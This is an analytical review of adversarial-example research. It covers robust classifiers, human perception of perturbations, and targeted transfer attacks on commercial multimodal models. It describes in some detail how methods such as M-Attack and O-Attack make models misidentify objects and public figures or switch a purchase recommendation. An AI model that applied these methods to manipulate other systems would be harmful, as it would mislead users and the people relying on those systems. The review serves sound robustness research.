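Shape and grain separate the classes equally well, because the grain differs less between classes but also varies less within them. The most efficient perturbation is in the direction of the classifier's weights. For the ordinary classifier, a perturbation of length 0.2, nearly all of it in the grain, moves an average cat to the boundary with dogs. For the robust classifier, the perturbation has to be five times as long and is mostly in the shape, so it makes the cat look more like the average dog. The robust classifier is less accurate on unperturbed images, scoring 85 per cent in this example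 compared with 92 per cent for the ordinary classifier.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that a major cause of adversarial examples, and perhaps the main one, is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. If three features share two dimensions at angles of 120 degrees, raising one by 1 lowers each of the others by 0.5. A perturbation could use this interference to change a feature without adding anything to the image that looks like that feature. Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness in small artificial networks, and that adversarial training changed superposition both in those networks and in ResNet18, an image classifier.

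*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two accounts. Adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, so it has fewer features to fit into the same space. When the researchers trained a network on artificial data whose non-robust features they knew in advance, it dropped exactly those features.

### Robust networks and human judgements

If robust networks rely on visible parts of objects, perturbations generated from them should affect people much more than perturbations generated from ordinary networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tested this with 119 people online in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023). Each image was about 6 degrees wide and appeared at the centre of gaze for 200 milliseconds, with no mask. Participants then chose among nine categories, including dog, bird, fish and insect. The perturbations came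 from an ordinary ResNet50 classifier and three adversarially trained versions of it.

The study limits the ℓ2 norm of a perturbation, the square root of the sum of its squared changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. For an image 224 pixels square, a perturbation that changes every value by the full budget ε has the norm

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \varepsilon\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388\,\varepsilon$$

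| Budget ε | Largest possible ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|
| 2/255 | 3.0 |
| 4/255 | 6.1 |
| 8/255 | 12.2 |
| 16/255 | 24.3 |
| 19.7/255 | 30.0 |

The main results are for an ℓ2 norm of 30, or a root-mean-square change of about 20 on the 0 to 255 scale. Because an ℓ2 limit does not cap individual pixels, an attack could also put the whole change into a tenth of the image, where the root-mean-square change would be about 62.

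At this norm, perturbations from the network trained with a budget of 3 stopped people from reporting the original category about 90 per cent of the time. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Perturbations from the ordinary network had very little effect on people's answers and did not move them towards the target. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target category, within the same norm, did not work either. The disruption hardly changed between viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds, so it does not depend on brief viewing.

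Gaziv and colleagues call these norms low because random noise of the same size does not stop people from recognising objects, and because two typical photographs are about 130 apart. The perturbations can still be easy to see, since a grating with the same root-mean-square change would have a contrast of about 45 per cent on mid-grey, about 90 times the threshold assumed earlier for 4 cycles per degree. People who report a bird are also not clearly mistaken when the perturbation has added feathers and a beak to a picture of a dog.

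The comparison between networks is more informative than the size of the effect. Perturbations of norm 30 made with ordinary networks should be easy to see, yet they did not move people towards the target. This supports the view that ordinary networks respond largely to signals people do not use. The 52 per cent human bias found with ordinary networks is compatible with this view, because a choice between two pictures can reveal influences far too weak to change a choice among nine categories.

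Disrupting people took a perturbation about twice as strong as the one that equally disrupted a second, separately trained robust network. In the earlier model of weighted pixel sums, the product of sensitivity and overlap would then be about one half. But this comparison is with a robust network, which takes a much larger perturbation to fool than an ordinary one.

### Shared features and different boundaries

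Reznik and colleagues found evidence that robust networks do not sort images into categories as people do. In their experiment, robust classifiers agreed with people only about half the time on images built to make them disagree. They used two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and two with self-attention, ViT-B/16 and Swin-L. The networks were adversarially trained with a budget of 4/255 and still classified 42 to 62 per cent of test photographs correctly under a strong attack at that budget.

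The images came from BigGAN, a generator that turns a list of numbers into a picture. A search algorithm varied the numbers until two classifiers assigned the picture to different classes with high confidence, for example lion and golden retriever. The images therefore contained object-like forms instead of noise and did not have to stay close to any photograph.

Ambiguous pictures do not explain the poor agreement. On images that all ten viewers classified the same way, the four classifiers still matched people only 45 to 55 per cent of the time. When participants said they were certain, the classifiers matched them 48 to 53 per cent of the time, while the majority answer of the other viewers matched them about 93 per cent of the time. In a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's probabilities, that classifier reached 86 to 88 per cent, so the design allowed high agreement.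 On a measure that took confidence into account, the two convolutional networks showed a weak positive link with people.

The four classifiers did better on images designed to make other pairs disagree, matching people's judgements 65 to 72 per cent of the time. Much of the failure was therefore specific to the classifier under attack. Among the 17 classifiers not used to make the images, agreement with people ranged from 61 to 73 per cent and was not clearly related to robustness.

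The study shows that a model doesn't necessarily share people's category boundaries just because it is robust or because its perturbations influence people's judgments. Suppose that a person and a network both judge "dog" from the same feature, but the person requires a value of at least 1 and the network at least 2. Any perturbation that raises the feature pushes both towards "dog", yet they disagree on every image with a value between 1 and 2, and a search for disagreement will find those images. Adversarial training gives the network little information about where the boundary should lie, because it only keeps answers stable close to the training photographs.

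These findings don't contradict those of Gaziv and colleagues, which concern the direction in which perturbations move people. The networks also differed, since Reznik and colleagues tested only classifiers trained against a limit on each pixel value. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations from networks trained this way moved people much less than those from networks trained against an ℓ2 limit. The networks whose perturbations moved people most might agree with people more closely than the ones Reznik and colleagues tested.

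*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* reports a related failure: classifiers still name an object correctly after large changes to the image have made the object hard for people to recognise. Adversarial training did not prevent this. The human evidence comes from a pilot with five people, and most of the comparison uses a second network in place of human viewers.

### How large a network's categories are

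In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation for the gap between networks and people. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to the class with high confidence, usually above 90 per cent. They sample it by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network's confidence passes that level.

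They estimate the dimension of this set, roughly the number of independent ways in which its images vary, by two methods. The participation ratio uses the variances λ of the samples along their main directions of variation:

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in others, d is 20. If nearly all the variation is in one direction, d is close to 1.

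The second method compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, r₁ and r₂. In d dimensions, the chance that r₂/r₁ exceeds a value m is m to the power −d. The typical ratio is therefore about 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.001 in 500. This method underestimates the dimension unless the number of samples is enormous, so the results for networks are lower bounds.

| Set of images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
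|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary classifier's set, out of 3,072 dimensions | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust classifiers' sets | about 250 | at least 150 |
| Larger photographs of one type of scene | about 20 | about 45 |
| CLIP's set, out of 150,528 dimensions | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues infer that networks confidently accept exponentially many images as members of a class that people would reject. A set of accepted images that extends in nearly every direction also comes close to nearly every image, so a small perturbation should be enough to reach it. Across 18 classifiers, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust, and random images lay further from their sets. In most cases, images sampled from the sets looked like noise. Only samples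 from the most robust classifiers showed recognisable animals, and only for the classes with the lowest dimensions. This fits the finding that perturbations from robust networks affect people.

The CLIP result is especially relevant to multimodal models, but its similarity threshold is unusually high. Images counted as "a photo of a bedroom" if their similarity to that text was at least 0.6, but photographs typically reach only about 0.3 for a simple description, so the set would exclude most real photographs of bedrooms. The set for a meaningless string of letters also had about the same dimension. The result does show that, by CLIP's measure, noise can match a caption far better than a real photograph does.

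The argument that infers vulnerability from dimension is weaker, because dimension alone does not determine how close an image is to the wrong class. In the example with two directions, shape and grain, the images that each classifier confidently calls a cat fill part of a plane. Both sets therefore have two dimensions, but the robust classifier withstands changes five times as large as the other classifier can.

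Salvatore and colleagues support the link by modelling the set as an ellipsoid at a random position. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, the average squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension rises to its maximum. That is still a norm of about 7, four times the largest possible under a perturbation limit of 8/255 per pixel value. In real networks the measured distances shrink further, towards zero, so the model reproduces the trend but not how small successful attacks can be. The evidence from the 18 classifiers is a correlation, and adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robustness separately.

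Salvatore and colleagues compared the networks with human perception without testing any people. They used photographs of each class to represent all the images that people would assign to it, but people also recognise cats in drawings, in strange colours and under heavy noise. They sampled the images that the networks assign to each class by starting from noise, and a fair comparison would sample the images that people assign to it in the same way.

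Gaziv and colleagues came close to doing this when they used perturbations with a norm of 30 to push images of pure noise towards a category. People chose the intended category 70 per cent of the time, although the images for some categories often looked unconvincing. If the noise varied independently in every pixel, the participation ratio of such images would exceed 4,000 even if the perturbations varied in only 20 directions. The ratio for photographs is about 20, so part of the reported gap probably comes from sampling the two sets differently.

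## Whether perturbations that are harder to see transfer less between models

If perturbations transfer between models because they contain features that people also use, making them harder to see should make them transfer less. Several studies of multimodal models allow a partial test of this because they measured how attack success changes with the perturbation budget, some with full access to the model and some without.

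### White-box attacks at small budgets

A white-box attack shows how small a change can be and still alter one model's answer, because the attack does not have to transfer to other models. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar attacked Qwen3-VL and the older Qwen2.5-VL using 469 pairs of photographs, each an original and a target. They counted a full replacement only if the model named the target object as the main one, confirmed that it was in the image and denied that the original object was.

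| Budget ε | Qwen3-VL: confirmed the target | Qwen3-VL: full replacement | Qwen2.5-VL: confirmed the target | Qwen2.5-VL: full replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% | 38.8% | 6.8% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% | 79.5% | 33.0% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% | 96.4% | 66.1% |

On Qwen3-VL, the rate of full replacement rose from almost zero at 1/255 to 72 per cent at 16/255. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the answers, and nobody checked its scores against human judgement. Some of the confirmations at 2/255 may also have been unrelated to the perturbation. Under another attack, which almost never made the model name the target, the model still confirmed the target in 8 to 12 per cent of pairs at every budget. Some pairs came from closely related categories, which could explain such answers.

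An attack's success depends on which features it matches to the target, as well as on its budget. Qwen3-VL passes four sets of visual tokens to its language model, one at the input and three at early layers. At a budget of 4/255, matching only the input set gave full replacement in 12.6 per cent of pairs, while matching only the other three gave it in 50.1 per cent.

Even smaller changes were enough for video. The test used 128 pairs of five-second clips and a budget of 1/255, which lets each pixel value change by one step. Qwen3-VL confirmed the target in 70.3 per cent of pairs and met all three conditions in 35.9 per cent. At 2/255, these figures were 90.6 and 63.3 per cent. The number of frames does not seem to explain this, since success was nearly as high with 4 sampled frames as with 20. The clips and the photographs came from different collections, so it is unclear whether video itself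 is easier to attack.

Random speckle at 1/255 on plain grey would be at about two thirds of the strength needed to reach the assumed threshold around 4 cycles per degree, so people could easily miss it. In the main video test, the model sampled 10 of the 150 frames in each clip, and the attack changed only those. Someone watching the whole clip would see each altered frame for about a thirtieth of a second. An attacker with full access to a model can therefore probably change its answers with perturbations that most viewers would not see.

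### Transfer to commercial models

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues relied on transfer from public CLIP encoders. In their test of 90 altered photographs of ten public figures at 8/255, Grok 4.2 named the intended wrong person in 54.4 per cent of cases, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 48.9 per cent, Llama 4 Maverick in 35.6 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.2 per cent. In 84 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on the model, they failed to name the person actually shown.

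At 4/255, the four models almost never named the intended person, and they named that person much more often at 16/255 than at 8/255. In the white-box study, Qwen3-VL named the target as the main object in 54.2 per cent of pairs at 4/255. The transfer attack needed about twice the budget to reach a similar rate on Grok 4.2, the most susceptible of the four. This comparison is rough because the models differ and because mistaking one celebrity for another is a different error from mistaking a dog for a cat.

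This gap comes from which model the perturbation was optimised on, not from limits of human vision. A perturbation at 4/255 that was optimised on Qwen3-VL and succeeds on it may be just as hard to see as one at 4/255 that was optimised on another model and fails on Grok 4.2.

A smaller budget can be enough when the question is easier. The researchers showed six models photographs of an Apple Watch and a Samsung watch and asked which to buy. All six chose the Apple Watch. Most chose the Samsung after a perturbation of 4/255 pushed the Apple Watch photograph towards a toy watch made of candy. A model could change its choice without seeing a candy watch, as long as the Apple Watch looked a little worse.

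Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues suggest that strong transfer may inherently require larger patterns, and that visible features may partly explain why their attacks transfer. They also mention that visibility varied considerably at 8/255, with some perturbations barely noticeable. They could have used this variation to test the link directly, by asking people to rate how noticeable each of the 90 perturbations was and checking whether the more noticeable ones fooled more models.

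In the study, transfer also depended on factors other than the budget. Most of the gain came in the first 10,000 optimisation steps. After that, success on Gemini 3.1 Pro fell slightly, probably because the perturbation became too closely fitted to CLIP. Attacks worked better between people of the same sex, but the study included only ten people, so pose and composition may account for this.

Like people, models can notice that an image has been perturbed and still misidentify what it shows. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 a picture of a woman next to a copy perturbed towards a man, it described two people of different genders. Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking made the same kind of mistake. When asked which picture had been manipulated, all three correctly chose the perturbed one because of its visible fine noise.

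### Recognisable content in perturbations

There is some evidence that perturbations that transfer contain shapes people can recognise. For example, both people and a separate network could recognise objects in the averaged perturbations of Menn and colleagues. However, those attacks were untargeted, and the recognisable object was the one already in the photograph.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made a similar argument about targeted attacks on multimodal models in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. They found that in earlier perturbations that had failed to transfer, the pixel changes were spread almost evenly over the allowed range, with little discernible structure. Depending on the attack and the model, 6 to 76 per cent of the answers to these images were vague, using words such as "blurry" or "abstract". The models seemed to detect the perturbation without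 identifying a particular object in it.

The researchers' attack, M-Attack, takes a random crop of the image at each step, enlarges it to full size and adjusts the pixels to move the crop's features closer to those of the target. Because the crop keeps changing, parts of the image have to match the target's features on their own. The researchers optimised each perturbation on three CLIP encoders. They compared M-Attack with AttackVLM, an earlier attack that matches whole images on one encoder.

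| Budget ε | M-Attack on GPT-4o | M-Attack on Gemini 2.0 | M-Attack on Claude 3.5 | AttackVLM, all three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% | 0–2% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% | 0–2% |
| 16/255 | 95% | 78% | 29% | 0–2% |

M-Attack's average pixel change was slightly smaller than AttackVLM's at every budget, so its advantage did not come from a stronger perturbation. Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute the advantage to clearer details of the target. Their published perturbations show recognisable shapes, but only after they magnified the changes fivefold and increased the sharpness and colour. They also knew what each target was, which makes faint shapes easier to find.

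Frequent cropping may also help by making it harder for the attack to exploit peculiarities of the encoders it uses. When the researchers matched whole images instead, the perturbed picture came closest to the target according to those encoders but transferred worst, probably because the attack had exploited such peculiarities. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions stops working when the crop changes. This could lead to both better transfer and clearer shapes, even if the shapes themselves did nothing to mislead the commercial models.

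Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues optimised random noise to match CLIP's features for the text "Elon Musk is smoking". The resulting image contained a figure resembling Musk with a cigarette, along with legible fragments of the words. When they gave it to Grok 4.2 as the basis for a new picture, Grok produced a realistic image of Musk smoking. They interpret this as a sign that their perturbations work at the level of concepts. The example shows what CLIP associates with the text, but it doesn't show what a perturbation of 8/255 contains, because they didn't start from a photograph that had to stay nearly unchanged.

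### Universal perturbations that look like buildings

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image. *X-Transfer Attacks* instead optimised universal patterns at 12/255 on up to 64 CLIP encoders, a few at a time, favouring those that the current pattern had not yet fooled.

The researchers tested the patterns on nine other CLIP encoders. A pattern optimised on a single encoder reduced classification accuracy by an average of 48.4 per cent of its original value, compared with 69.2 per cent for one optimised on 16 encoders and 75.6 per cent for one optimised on 64. On four older multimodal models (OpenFlamingo, LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2), the strongest pattern lowered scores for captioning pictures and answering questions by 4 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the test.

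As the number of encoders grew, the patterns became more effective and looked clearer to the researchers. The budget stayed at 12/255, so a larger limit on pixel changes cannot explain this. That makes the result better evidence of a link between recognisable content and transfer than a comparison across budgets would be. However, using more encoders could have increased both clarity and transfer, and the researchers judged clarity by eye themselves, without asking independent viewers.

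However, clear shapes do not always predict the model's answer. Many of these patterns look like buildings to people, but CLIP associated them with various other things, including cheese. The universal attack had no target class, so this is consistent with the evidence that targeted perturbations often resemble their targets.

### O-Attack and its measure of imperceptibility

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is an apparent counterexample to the prediction that less visible perturbations transfer less well. It reports that its attack, O-Attack, improves both transfer and imperceptibility. Like M-Attack, O-Attack uses three CLIP encoders, but it matches the target in several of their late layers rather than only the last. It also switches off random parts of the encoders while optimising and penalises perturbations that work much better on some encoders than on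 others.

With a budget of 16/255, O-Attack succeeded an average of 77.1 per cent of the time across ten commercial models and 81.7 per cent across 14 other widely used models. The table shows its success rate at different budgets for six of the commercial models: Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3.5. MPCAttack is another recent competing method. The figure in brackets is the root-mean-square (RMS) change in pixel values on the 0 to 255 scale, converted from the published norms.

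| Budget ε | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 12.2% (5.9) | 33.2% (6.5) | 34.3% (6.6) | 47.7% (6.3) |
| 12/255 | 29.7% (8.3) | 55.7% (9.1) | 60.2% (9.3) | 67.3% (8.8) |
| 16/255 | 39.7% (10.1) | 69.2% (11.4) | 69.7% (12.0) | 81.4% (10.9) |

The claim about imperceptibility is based on these norms, which measure the average size of the pixel changes, and was not tested with human observers. O-Attack's changes were slightly smaller than those of M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack but larger than M-Attack's at every budget. The difference between 10.9 and 11.4 is less than half a decibel, and nobody has shown that people would notice it.

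Comparing attacks at different budgets is more useful. O-Attack at 8/255 succeeded more often than M-Attack at 16/255, with an RMS change smaller by a factor of 1.6. But if O-Attack's patterns were more than 1.6 times as visible for the same RMS change, its perturbations would still be easier to see, and this result would not show that it is the better attack at equal visibility. That is possible, because a pattern with all its energy in the octave around 4 cycles per degree is about seven times as strong in that octave as random speckle with the same RMS change. Nie and colleagues report that O-Attack produces cleaner contours and more coherent objects than M-Attack, whose perturbations look more fragmented or are dominated by irregular fine detail. Coherent contours probably put more energy into the frequencies that people see best.

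These figures also depend on how success is defined. Nie and colleagues asked each model to describe the perturbed image and the target image, then had a language model score the similarity of the descriptions from 0 to 1. An attack succeeded if the score exceeded 0.5. The scoring instructions allow extra content that does not contradict the target, so a description that mixes the two pictures can pass. In one example, the original showed a motorboat and the target showed sheep in a field, and several models described sheep in a red vehicle marked "Yamaha". Such an answer would not have counted as a full replacement in the white-box study if the model had also confirmed that a boat was present.

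Li, Zhao and colleagues used a similar score but required only 0.3, so their 95 per cent success on GPT-4o is not comparable with M-Attack's 29.1 per cent on GPT-5.4 in the later study. The difference does not show that OpenAI's models have become more robust. M-Attack's success rate on Claude was 29 per cent for version 3.5 and 37 per cent for version 3.7 with the looser threshold, and 42.8 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 with the stricter one. Newer Claude models do not seem to have been harder to fool, although the studies used different sets of images.

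Nie and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering made GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 more resistant to attack. Reasoning did not consistently reduce the attacks' success on either model. O-Attack succeeded on GPT-5.5 in 64 per cent of cases without reasoning and 70 per cent with high reasoning effort.

### Transfer at equal visibility

A larger budget makes a perturbation both more visible and more successful. For M-Attack-V2, people's d′ rose from 0.88 at 8/255 to 1.85 at 16/255, while average success on the six commercial models rose from 33.2 to 69.2 per cent. Because the budget raises both, the correlation between visibility and success is weak evidence about whether models respond to what people see.

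A simple model shows why. Suppose that visibility V and the effect T on an unknown model both grow in proportion to the budget:

$$V = h\,\varepsilon, \qquad T = m\,\varepsilon, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T = \frac{m}{h}\,V$$

Here h measures how visible the pattern is to people for a given budget, and m measures how strongly it affects the model. V and T correlate perfectly across budgets for any positive h and m. For example, people might see only a perturbation's coarse blotches while the model responds only to its fine grain. Doubling the budget would still double both V and T.

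Researchers would learn more by comparing attacks at equal visibility. They could adjust the strength of each perturbation until people picked the perturbed image from a pair 75 per cent of the time, then measure how often it fooled models that were not used to optimise it. If transfer came mainly from what people see, the attacks should transfer about equally well. If one attack transferred much better than another, some of its effect would have to come from something that does not make it more visible.

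No published study appears to have tested whether perturbations that are harder to see transfer less between models. The closest evidence comes from combining attack success rates from other papers with the test in which ten people picked out the images that looked most perturbed. All the figures are for a perturbation limit of 16/255.

| Attack | Images people picked as perturbed | Success on GPT-4o (Li, Zhao and colleagues) | Average success on ten commercial models (Nie and colleagues) |
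|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% | 42% | 2.1% |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 9% | not tested |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% | not tested | 65.5% |
| M-Attack | 30% | 95% | 36.2% |

AnyAttack was by far the most noticeable but transferred much less well than M-Attack in both studies. M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 were about equally noticeable, yet M-Attack-V2 succeeded nearly twice as often on the ten commercial models. These results are weak evidence against the idea that transfer depends mainly on visibility, because only ten people took part, the percentages show only how the attacks ranked against one another, and the success rates came from different sets of images. M-Attack-V2 also used four encoders, one more than M-Attack.

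By contrast, Zhang, Li and colleagues found that perturbations people mostly could not see did not transfer between image-quality models. But they had optimised each perturbation on a single model, which usually leads to poor transfer whether or not people can see the perturbation. A fair test would require optimising the faint perturbations on several models together.

### Transfer from shared encoders and training data

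Models can share signals that people do not use. To see how this would produce transfer, suppose that each encoder responds to an image through a weighted sum of pixel values, as in the earlier examples. Let the weights of encoder k be

$$w_k = \sqrt{r}\;c + \sqrt{1-r}\;u_k$$

where c is a pattern common to all the encoders, u_k is specific to one of them, and r is the overlap between any two encoders. All the patterns have length 1 and are unrelated to each other. An attacker who optimises a perturbation of fixed total size on K encoders together then achieves the following fraction of the white-box effect on a new encoder:

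$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r + (1-r)/K}}$$

If r is 0.25, the fraction is 25 per cent with one encoder, 35 per cent with three and 44 per cent with ten. It cannot exceed 50 per cent, so a transfer attack would need at least twice the white-box budget. Adding encoders helps because the parts specific to each encoder average out, but each additional encoder helps less than the one before. The published results follow this pattern. O-Attack succeeded in 60 to 75 per cent of cases with one or two encoders, 81.4 per cent with three and 82.2 per cent with four. The universal perturbations also improved much less between 16 and 64 encoders than between 1 and 16.

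This calculation has no term for human vision, so the perturbation would transfer equally well whether the common pattern c was the outline of a cat or a fine texture that means nothing to people.

Encoders might share such a pattern because one model contains a version of the other. *X-Transfer Attacks* lists LLaVA among the multimodal models built on CLIP encoders. Of the 24 models in the main comparison by Nie and colleagues, LLaVA 1.6 was the most vulnerable to both O-Attack (95.5 per cent) and M-Attack. Seed 2.0 was the least vulnerable to O-Attack, at 49.2 per cent. The vision encoders of many commercial models are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much they have in common with CLIP.

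Separately built encoders can still organise images in similar ways. Nie and colleagues measured this with centred kernel alignment (CKA). They passed 1,000 photographs through two models and compared the resulting tables of features, X and Y, which have one row per photograph and an average of zero in each column:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top} Y\rVert_F}$$

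The double bars with F denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA equals 1 when two models arrange the photographs in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale. The late layers of CLIP were similar to those of LLaVA 1.6 and InternVL 3.5, and some earlier layers matched better than the last ones. This was part of the reason for attacking several layers. The analysis covered only two multimodal models, and a high CKA does not guarantee that a perturbation will transfer.

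According to *X-Transfer Attacks*, CLIP encoders trained on satellite and aerial pictures produced universal perturbations that looked like such pictures. Encoders trained on similar collections could therefore share patterns that come from the training data. Architecture also affects transfer. Perturbations from convolutional encoders transferred poorly to encoders that use self-attention, while transfer in the opposite direction worked better. A difference in how visible the perturbations are to people would not explain this asymmetry.

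However, shared training could also produce human-like features. CLIP learns from captions, which mostly name things that people can see. Learning what cats look like to people helps any encoder trained this way match a photograph with the words "a cat on some steps". The common pattern c is therefore likely to contain some features that people use and others that just happen to help match images with text. A blind test could estimate the balance by magnifying perturbations that transfer between multimodal models and asking people who do not know the targets to name them.
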